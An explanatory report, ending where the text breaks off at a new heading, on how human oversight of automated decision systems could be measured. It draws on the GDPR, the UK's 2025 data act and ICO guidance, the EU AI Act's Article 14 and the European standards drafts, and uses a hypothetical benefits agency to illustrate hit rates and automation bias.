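# Measurable standards for human oversight of automated decision-making

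## What is human oversight of automated decisions, and what would it take to measure it?

Human oversight of automated decision-making means having people monitor software that makes or recommends decisions about individuals, with the power to intervene when it goes wrong. Laws in many countries now require it, in the hope that people will catch the software's errors. Whether they do can be tested in principle, but testing is difficult in practice. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that it remains hard to define when oversight is "effective", and that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

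### Software that decides about people

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or recommends one that someone else then makes. It need not involve artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn from data.

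*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes two typical cases of automated decision-making. In the first, a social security system uses a claimant's profile to decide whether they are entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. In the second, a bank's system uses a customer's spending habits and repayment history to decide instantly whether to offer a higher credit limit, and no employee looks at the case unless the customer challenges the outcome. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's report on recruitment, gives a hiring example in which a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green, and a manager picks who goes through to the next stage.

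(The ICO itself uses "automated decision-making" in a narrower, legal sense, for significant decisions in which no person has any meaningful part. On that usage the hiring tool falls outside the term if the manager really weighs up each applicant, and inside it if the manager does not. The wider sense is the handier one for a discussion of oversight, which always brings a person in. The guidance was also still a draft when the ICO (2026) took comments on it, from 31 March to 29 May.)

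Organisations adopt these systems because they are quick and treat like cases alike, but the same speed and consistency spread their mistakes. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that a fault such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people, whereas a clerk using an old rulebook would affect only the cases they handled. Human overseers are meant to help because they may be better at unusual cases and ethical judgement. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) repeats an irony noted by earlier critics, that organisations often buy such a system because they expect it to outperform human experts, then ask those same experts to catch its errors.

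### A working definition

In the summer of 2025, computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to define human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents their definition of oversight as "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Their oversight is effective if it makes harms from the system less likely and less severe.

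The word "deliberate" excludes a colleague who happens to notice a mistake; an organisation has to assign the role and train someone for it. The definition also allows several people to share the work, so a caseworker might check individual decisions while a developer looks for patterns across thousands. Oversight counts as effective only if it prevents harm, however hard the overseer works.

Gaube and colleagues were writing about AI, but the definition doesn't depend on how the software works, so it applies equally well to a rule-based benefits system.

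### Where the overseer stands

An overseer can decide each case, watch and intervene, or review cases afterwards. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) separate these roles by asking what would happen if the overseer did nothing.

When a person decides each case, the system recommends, and no decision takes effect until the person acts. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. A compulsory sign-off is also a gate, even if it has become routine.

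Where a person watches and intervenes, the system's decision goes ahead unless the person stops or changes it. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. The amount of time the person has doesn't affect this classification. If an agency holds a day's decisions overnight so that someone can look through them before release, that person is still a switch, because they can correct a decision before it takes effect.

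A person who reviews a sample of decisions afterwards is too late to change them, but can change how the system behaves in future, for instance by adjusting its settings or having its developers retrain it.

Not everyone counts all of these as oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the word for people who correct a process from outside. They treat a person who checks decisions before they take effect as part of the process, though one employee may hold both roles. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can still prevent the harm at that point. The ICO's draft says that occasional spot checks cannot make a decision-making process meaningfully human, because some decisions will go out unchecked. Gaube and colleagues take the broadest view and include people who work from aggregate data over days or weeks. The disagreement is partly about purpose. A review that improves future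 decisions may help later claimants, but it does nothing for someone who has already been refused a benefit.

The overseer's position also affects what can be measured. A gate leaves a record for every case, but a switch leaves one only when the overseer intervenes. Without a record, the overseer may have examined the decision and agreed with it, or nobody may have looked.

### Ten thousand claims

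In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency uses a system to grant or refuse 10,000 claims, and the system gets 500 of them wrong. Its errors include both refusing people who qualify and paying people who do not. An overseer may reverse any decision before the agency sends out its letters, and any decision the overseer does not reverse goes out unchanged.

Only four things can happen to a claim.

| | Overseer keeps the decision | Overseer changes the decision |
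|---|---|---|
| **System was right (9,500 claims)** | The right decision goes out (correct rejection) | A right decision becomes a wrong one (false alarm) |
| **System was wrong (500 claims)** | The error reaches the claimant (miss) | The overseer corrects the error (hit) |

The names in parentheses come from the psychology of signal detection. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) uses them to study how performance declines over long watches. In the agency's case, the signal is an error by the system. A "correct rejection" means that the overseer rightly concluded there was no error, not that a claim was refused.

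An overseer can therefore fail by leaving errors in place or by introducing new ones, and Sterz and colleagues find both failures in the research literature. Some people rely on the system too much and miss its errors, while others trust it too little, or themselves too much, and override accurate outputs. An overseer who reverses more right decisions than wrong ones leaves the agency with more errors than having no overseer would.

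The case is simpler than real benefits work because each claim is either granted or refused, so reversing a wrong decision always produces the right one. If the system also set the amount to pay, an overseer could spot a wrong sum and replace it with another wrong sum, and the table would need a fifth cell for that outcome.

### Standards, requirements, measures and thresholds

A standard is a document, and a requirement is a clause in it. For management-system standards, the international bodies ISO and IEC define a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory"; the Institute for Standardization of Serbia reproduces this wording in its glossary entry *requirement*. A measure is a number that shows how far someone meets a requirement, and a threshold is the value the number must reach.

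The agency might adopt a standard with a clause saying that overseers shall correct wrong decisions. The measure could be the share of wrong decisions that they correct, known as the hit rate, and the threshold could be 80 per cent. (That figure is only an illustration.)

Many requirements come with no measure. Langer and colleagues imagine a checklist for auditors with items such as "There is a stop button", which needs no number because the auditor only has to check whether the button exists. Another item is that the overseer "has received adequate training". An auditor could tick that just as quickly after glancing at a certificate, but nobody has set the threshold for "adequate" training.

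Setting a threshold is only partly a technical job. The agency can use data to measure what share of errors its overseers catch, but not to determine what share is enough. Baum and Laux make the general point that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Someone therefore has to choose the threshold and be accountable for that choice.

### Presence, ability and effect

Oversight requirements are worded similarly but require very different things. Under some, a person must be present; under others, the person must be able to intervene, or the person's work must reduce harm.

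A human's presence is the easiest part of oversight to check, but it guarantees the least. In the ICO's hiring example, a manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although a person clicked on every rejection, the ICO classes the rejections of red candidates as solely automated because the manager merely rubber-stamped them. The example reflects what employers told the ICO. Its *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from more than 30 of them and concludes that many are likely relying on solely automated decisions, although most thought they were using the tools only for support. These employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding can't be used to estimate how common this is among employers generally.

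Ability asks more. The ICO's draft expects the person to have the authority and discretion to alter a decision, suitable training, and involvement at a point when a change is still possible. Sterz and colleagues arrive at four conditions by a more philosophical route:

- causal power, meaning that the overseer's action really changes the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and knows what to do about it;
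- self-control, which includes being able to keep one's attention on the task (a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails this condition);
- fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer actually wants to reduce the risk.

In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group lacked causal power because, as the EDPS recounts, it could not change how the algorithm was applied.

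The definition by Gaube and colleagues requires human oversight to have an effect, which the ability to oversee does not ensure. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. They were qualified and free to disagree, but automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, made them less accurate.

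Sterz and colleagues would say that an overseer who meets their four conditions *is* effective, so their account distinguishes less sharply between ability and effect. For a standard-setter, the two differ mostly in when they can be checked and what evidence is needed. An inspector can check authority, training and access to files before a system goes live, but can measure the harm prevented only in a trial or in use. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, could be read as requiring either ability or effect.

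### Getting from an idea to a number

Effective oversight can't be observed directly, so an agency that wants to measure it has to choose something observable to stand for it. This choice is called operationalisation. For example, the agency might count how many decisions its overseers reverse and treat a high count as a sign of effective oversight.

The number of reversed decisions would be a poor measure of oversight because it lacks validity, meaning that it does not capture what it is meant to capture. An overseer who reverses decisions at random could score as well as one who finds real errors. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. If two inspectors re-examine the same 100 files and agree on which decisions were wrong, their judgement is reliable, but it may still be invalid if both are using outdated rules.

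The inspectors need ground truth, the correct answer against which to judge a decision. For a benefit claim, that might be the result of a full investigation into the claimant's income and circumstances. The four-way table is hard to fill in because ground truth is hard to get. The agency's software logs which decisions the overseer kept and which the overseer changed, which gives the column totals. The row totals depend on how many decisions were wrong, and outside an invented case, an agency does not know which 500 those are. It has to investigate a sample again, or plant known errors among the real claims and see who notices. Appeals are easier to use, but they mostly reveal wrongful refusals, since people who were wrongly paid have no reason to complain.

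Even a full investigation would not settle some questions. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Yet *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) lists both unfairness and inaccuracy among the risks that oversight should reduce.

Measuring an overseer's effect also requires estimating how much harm would have occurred without the overseer. This is easy in the invented case, because the system's original decisions are on record and all 500 errors would have gone out. It is harder when the overseer reviews samples afterwards. If errors decrease in the months after a review, the cause may be the review, a software update or a change in who is applying.

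The remaining difficulty is severity, because a small overpayment and a refusal that causes a family to lose its home each count as one error in the table. An overseer who catches mostly small overpayments could have a better hit rate than one who catches fewer errors but stops the most harmful ones. To measure harm as Gaube and colleagues define it, the agency would have to decide how much worse one error is than another, which it cannot determine from its logs.

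## What does the law ask of human overseers?

The main European and British laws on automated decisions do not specify what share of a system's errors an overseer must catch. The few numbers they contain are mostly headcounts and deadlines. The laws differ in whether a person must merely be present, be able to intervene, or actually reduce harm, and the requirement can change between neighbouring paragraphs of the same statute.

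### Presence under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* reproduces this wording, which the UK shared until 2026. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for a human to step in.

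Read literally, Article 22 requires only that a person take part. The decision is then no longer "solely" automated and the article stops applying, however little that person knows. Regulators read it more strictly. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, quotes European guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". On that reading, the person also needs some ability, though neither the article nor the guidelines quantify it.

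In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case about whether any human was involved in its decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's software suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or after low customer ratings, and permanently barred drivers whose ratings stayed low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, gives the ground for the fine as the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the authority is right about the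 facts, the case will do little to clarify how good a reviewer has to be, because no one reviewed these decisions.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 is harder to apply when a person is involved but follows the software anyway. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

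Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, interpret the test as whether the automated step was decisive for the final outcome. A score can count as the decision even if a bank employee has full power, in substance as well as on paper, to depart from it. So after SCHUFA, the ability to depart from the score is not always enough, and the person must also have had some influence on the outcome.

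The court set no percentage for "strongly", and choosing one would be difficult. The benefits agency's system gets 9,500 of 10,000 claims right, so a perfect overseer would leave 95 per cent of its decisions unchanged, while an overseer who never opened a file would leave 100 per cent unchanged. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that the software is really deciding, unless it is also known how often the software is right.

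The Dutch consultation paper instead approaches influence through questions, grouped under four headings (the human, technology and design, process, and governance), and says it is "not a checklist". The questions include whether the reviewers, whom it calls assessors, have more information than the algorithm and whether they can correct its data. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the assessor sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, an intermediary handling insurance claims tells its assessors not to find for policyholders too often, so they are present and competent but have little freedom to decide.

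The paper gives no thresholds, so an organisation could answer all these questions honestly and still not know whether it had passed. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens took comments until April 2025 and planned a revised version for later that year.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the word "meaningful" into statute. It replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as the solicitor Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

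The new articles also changed the consequences of failing that test. Organisations generally could not make significant decisions by software alone under the old rule, but now they generally can if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on sensitive data such as health records, so an agency that automated disability claims would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis backed by a substantial public interest. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. Those regulations could set a performance figure, but the articles themselves do not contain one.

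In its draft guidance, the ICO expects the person overseeing decisions to have authority and training and to be involved at the right time. The person should also assess every decision, taking into account the data and factors behind it. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

Because the test applies decision by decision, an average cannot satisfy it. If the agency's staff properly considered 9,000 claims and waved through the other 1,000, those 1,000 would be solely automated decisions, even if every one of them was correct. Proper consideration is also expensive. At six minutes a claim, 10,000 claims would take 1,000 hours of staff time. (The ICO sets no minimum time; six minutes is an invented figure.)

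The criteria mostly concern the overseer's ability, but they also concern results, since the ICO wants the review to have "actual impact on the outcome". A review can change outcomes without making them more accurate. An overseer who studies each file and reverses many correct decisions has plainly been involved, but has made the agency's work worse.

The ICO's criteria leave a lot open to interpretation, as one of its examples shows. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. It doesn't say whether the manager looked at anything beyond the clocking-in data, which is the first thing someone applying the Dutch questions would ask. A manager who looked only at that data would miss the dentist's appointment.

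### Review after the decision

A person can also enter the process later, when someone complains. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this human intervention and distinguishes it from human involvement. Involvement happens before the decision takes effect and helps determine whether the decision was solely automated. People have a right to intervention after a solely automated decision, along with rights to an explanation, to put their side, and to contest the outcome.

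An agency that let its software decide all 10,000 claims could therefore comply with the UK rules if it met the conditions for automation and had qualified staff review the claims that people challenged. The reviewers need much the same authority, training and access to the facts as someone who oversees decisions before they are made. They must also consider any new evidence from the claimant. Spot checks cannot replace the right to a review, because the review has to start at the claimant's request.

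The guidance does set a specific deadline. The organisation must act on a request within one month, which it can extend by two more months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. A regulator can check whether the organisation met the deadline by comparing two dates on a file, but this doesn't measure the quality of the review.

The ICO also tells organisations to monitor the outcomes of these reviews, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. This is sensible, but the reviews, like appeals, will mostly reveal wrongful refusals, and will miss some of those because not every claimant asks for a review.

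The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presented this guidance as a draft after the consultation had closed, and no final version seems to have come out by early December 2026. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions should follow. The law firm Burges Salmon notes in *Automated decision-making* (2026) that regulations in force from 12 May require the ICO to prepare one, and the firm expected it to be published before the end of the year.

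### What organisations believe they are doing

If organisations' own accounts are accurate, meaningful human involvement is common. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely costs and benefits, cites a government survey of businesses that have adopted AI. Of those businesses, 84 per cent said they check automated outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and 2 per cent reported no oversight. In a separate survey for 2024, 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10 per cent of the large firms among them, reported using solely automated decision-making.

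The ICO infers in its assessment that the low figure reflects how many systems keep a human involved. Its recruitment report gives reason to doubt this. Most employers in that report thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO found that the employers could not consistently show how they stopped hiring managers from relying on the scores when they received many applications. Such employers would presumably have told a survey that they check outputs, so the 84 per cent is better read as the share of businesses that believe they have oversight.

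The ICO lets employers either give every candidate real consideration or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. When Zinc, a background-checking company, surveyed 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals in the UK, 37 per cent reported automating rejections entirely.

### The AI Act, item by item

Unlike the GDPR, which focuses on the decision, the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The benefits agency would be a deployer if it bought its software from a company.

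Langer and colleagues reprint Article 14, on human oversight, in full. The table sets out its contents and the main oversight duty in Article 26.

| Provision | Requirement | What kind | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Ability, arguably results | None |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Results, as an aim | None |
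| 14(3) | Measures fit the risk, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | Ability | None |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies | Ability | None |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Ability | None |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Ability | None |
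| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or override its output | Ability | None |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can interrupt the system so that it halts safely | Ability | None |
| 14(5) | Two people separately confirm a remote biometric identification | Presence and ability | Two |
| 26(2) | Deployer assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Presence and ability | None |

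The five items in Article 14(4) describe what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". None of them requires anyone to override the system. The only paragraph about harm is 14(2), which requires oversight to aim at reducing it, so a provider whose overseers caught nothing could still argue that it had met this duty.

Article 14 sets only one numerical requirement, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can lift this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there. Those fields probably account for much of the technology's use.

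How much a second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 4 per cent of false matches (0.2 × 0.2). If the same resemblances always mislead them both, the figure stays at 20 per cent. The word "separately" suggests independence, but the Act does not require anyone to measure it.

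Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. Deployers must also monitor how the system runs and tell the provider about risks. An inspector could use the logs to see which outputs went out unchanged, but not whether anyone had read them first.

Few of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that should supply the detail were late. The standard on human oversight was still in development in October 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated that month, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A transitional rule, reproduced in Eduverse's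 *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives providers and deployers of existing systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030.

*EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the Act's core requirements as intact. But the omnibus softened a related duty. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. It now requires them to take measures to *support the development* of that understanding. An inspector could in principle have tested staff to check compliance with the old wording, whereas a record of courses offered may now be enough.

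### Who has to prevent automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find nothing in the drafting history to explain why it names only automation bias. They mainly object that it puts the duty in the wrong place, or at least in only one of the two places where it belongs.

The provider must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias arises among people working at the deployer. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, both of which affect how much people over-rely on a system. Workload, training, tiredness and whether people must answer for their decisions also affect this, and they are largely up to the deployer. If the agency gave each overseer 400 claims a day, no on-screen warning would help much.

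Article 26(2), which sets out the deployer's duty, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read together with the article that does. On their reading, the legislature thought the bias important enough to name, so it must have meant "necessary competence, training, and authority" in Article 26(2) to cover it. They call this reading plausible but do not claim it is settled. A deployer could reply that legislators who named the bias in one article left it out of the other deliberately.

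Requiring awareness is also odd. A provider might satisfy the wording with a notice telling overseers that people tend to trust computers too much. A lighter workload might reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, but it falls outside the literal wording. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the reading that a notice is enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they want measures that make the bias less likely. They also warn that a provider anxious to comply could design its system to encourage doubt. Overseers would then reverse correct outputs, harming the deployer and the people whose claims they wrongly changed.

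The hardest part of their argument to answer is that automation bias is difficult to prove. A breach can lead to a substantial fine, so somebody may have to show that the bias occurred. One bad decision will rarely be enough, because an overseer who misses an error may have been biased, badly informed or just unlucky. Psychologists usually establish a bias from repeated decisions under controlled conditions, and re-creating an agency's working day for a court would be slow and expensive. No accepted standard test exists. Even with many decisions to examine, the court would need to know which were wrong, and the provider, the deployer and the judges may each measure fairness differently.

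For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses who review the overseers' working conditions. These experts might read the training material and check the time stamps. Approving 300 claims in ten minutes would suggest that an overseer paid little attention, though a slower pace would not prove that they paid more. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the European standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirement can change with the evidence. The most demanding version would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies are willing to require this. A less demanding version would use a checklist of known causes and remedies, vetted by psychologists.

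Automation bias also undermines an exemption in the Act. Article 6(3) lets some systems on the high-risk list avoid that classification, for instance if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Providers decide before launch whether their own systems qualify. But a tool intended only as support can still sway the person using it, and Article 14 does not apply to exempt tools.

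Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an agency could comply with the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Even if it trained its overseers, warned them about automation bias and gave them full authority, its decisions would be automated in the SCHUFA sense if the software's output was decisive. Laux and Ruschemeier also think SCHUFA's own scoring system is probably not "AI" as the Act defines it, so a simple scoring formula could be subject to the GDPR's test but not to Article 14.

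### North America

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy agency completed in 2025, resemble the British approach. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. The rules don't apply to a business if the person deciding knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. These conditions mainly concern the person's ability and set no error rate. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

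Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, relied on review after a decision had been made. People could appeal adverse decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and the appeal had to allow for human review where technically feasible. In 2025 lawmakers postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to rework it, so the current law may differ from the 2024 version.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the human role on a system's likely impact. A department fills in a questionnaire that scores this impact and places the system on one of four levels. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. The directive sets no comparable score for the person who makes that decision.

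## Who writes the technical standards, and what do the drafts require?

The AI Act leaves much of the detail of human oversight to European technical standards. Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. If the European rules ever include a figure for how well an overseer must perform, it will most likely appear in those standards.

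### How a draft gains legal force

A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. Companies don't have to follow it, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission explains that, under this presumption of conformity, public authorities would have to prove that the provider does not comply.

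The process starts with a formal request from the Commission, which lists the standards it wants and their deadlines. While the Commission drafts the request, CEN and CENELEC organise their input through a temporary group that includes experts nominated by their members, according to their training slides (CEN and CENELEC, 2026). The Commission made its first request on AI in 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025. Human oversight is one of ten subjects on the list.

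JTC 21, a joint committee of the two organisations, has worked on AI since June 2021, and its Working Group 4 handles human oversight. Experts join through their national standards bodies. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law to the experts but do not vote or draft. It also said that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and the way they fitted together.

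A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone may comment through a national standards body and the national bodies vote. The first of the AI Act drafts to reach this stage was prEN 18286, on quality management ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the enquiry drew 1,288 comments and that the draft failed because too few countries voted in favour, both by simple count and when weighted by population. The committee revised the text, and by July a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), listed the standard as published, so a failed enquiry need not delay a standard for years.

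Normally the national bodies hold a second, formal vote on the revised text. The Commission then assesses the published standard and decides whether to cite it. A member state or the European Parliament can still object after citation, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission assesses standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should also concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. This last criterion makes it harder to set a performance figure for overseers, because an overseer's hit rate depends partly on the software and partly on workload and training at the agency that uses it. A clause requiring the benefits agency's staff to correct 80 per cent of errors might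 well fail the criterion, but it would have a better chance if it instead required the provider to show that trained users reach that rate in a trial of the software.

If the standards are inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards.

### Late drafts and a shortcut

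Enquiries on the draft standards for risk management and logging were both due on 12 February 2025 but began about 15 months late, on 7 May and 28 May 2026 (CEN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026; CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). They also said that the Commission would assess every requested draft before its enquiry, which should catch problems earlier but adds a step.

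On 30 September 2025, the boards that supervise CEN's and CENELEC's technical work stopped registering new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In mid-October they adopted what CEN and CENELEC call an exceptional and temporary package of measures, meant to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would see only for information and final comments. If the enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote.

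Skipping the formal vote can also delay changes that commenters request. Suppose a consumer group points out during an enquiry that a clause on testing has no pass mark. Normally, the committee could add one before the formal vote. Under the shortcut, if enough countries approve the draft, CEN and CENELEC publish it and deal with the comment in the next version. Until then, providers could rely on the first version if the Commission cited it.

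CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry stays open to everyone, and that they consulted the bodies representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment before adopting the measures. The timetable has still slipped. CEN lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date for the risk management standard. The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027, so providers would have about eight months to adapt, less the time the Commission takes to review and cite the text.

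### The draft on human oversight

Human oversight originally shared a draft with logging and transparency. In March 2026, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, still paired it with transparency, but by July it had its own document, prEN 18229-3. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Germany's standards body published the English text on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Neither the result of the enquiry nor a detailed public account of the clauses seems to have come out by early December 2026.

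DIN publishes the table of contents of the document, which is about 30 pages long. The headings and page numbers show which subjects the drafters thought needed a clause and roughly how much space they gave each one, but not whether any clause sets a threshold.

The draft is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI. The standard would therefore affect an agency that buys its software mostly through the supplier, which may pass some measures on to the agency. The draft's contents list includes separate clauses on the conditions for doing so and on "limitations on residual risk".

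The draft sorts oversight into three classes of measure. Going by their names, they would work as follows at the benefits agency.

- **Retrospective review:** staff re-examine decisions after the system has made them, for instance a sample of last month's claims.
- **Alert-triggered intervention:** a person steps in when the system raises an alert. The EDPS gives an example in its 2025 report, where a welfare system alerts an operator because a claimant's income records conflict with the income they declared.
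- **Continuous monitoring:** a person watches the system while it runs and intervenes when something looks wrong.

None of these is obviously a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, where nothing takes effect until a person acts. The closest is a clause on remote biometric identification, headed "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs".

Alerts save the most labour, but the overseer depends on the system to detect the cases it handles badly. The EDPS lists this among the mistaken assumptions about oversight, since software may not recognise a case it is ill-equipped to handle. Alerts can also make oversight look more effective than it is. If the agency's system raised alerts on 300 of its 500 wrong decisions and the overseers corrected 270 of those, they would have caught 90 per cent of the errors they saw but only 54 per cent of all errors. A standard that set a hit rate for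 this class would have to specify which of these two rates applied.

The clauses on *reaction timeframe* and on cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time both come under risk management, which suggests that the provider has to work out how fast someone must act to prevent a given harm. At an agency that holds its decisions overnight, someone would have to act before the letters go out. Reaction time is easy to measure from a log that records when the alert appeared and when the person responded, but a fast response may still be wrong.

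The most surprising heading is *testing for automation bias*, because Laux and Ruschemeier had doubted that standards bodies would be willing to require such tests. The draft has a clause on them, but it must be less than a page long, since it and the clauses before and after it all start on page 21. That leaves room for a pass mark, but hardly for a full test procedure with tasks, sample sizes and scoring. Unless the clause refers to another document, the provider probably chooses most of these itself.

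For *intervention functions*, the draft closely follows the wording of Article 14, with separate clauses on disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state. For a claimant, overriding could mean replacing a refusal before the letter goes out, while reversing could mean undoing one that has already stopped their payments. An inspector can check each function by trying it, so this is probably the easiest part of the standard to verify, but probably also the least informative about whether overseers use the functions well.

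The clause on *reviewer independence* applies only to remote biometric identification, where the Act requires two people to confirm a match. One way to keep them independent is to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second. This would prevent copying, but the same resemblance could still mislead both. The biometric part also has a clause on reviewers' competence, which fits poorly with the Commission's criterion about products unless the provider only has to specify what competence its customers need.

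### Guidance without legal force

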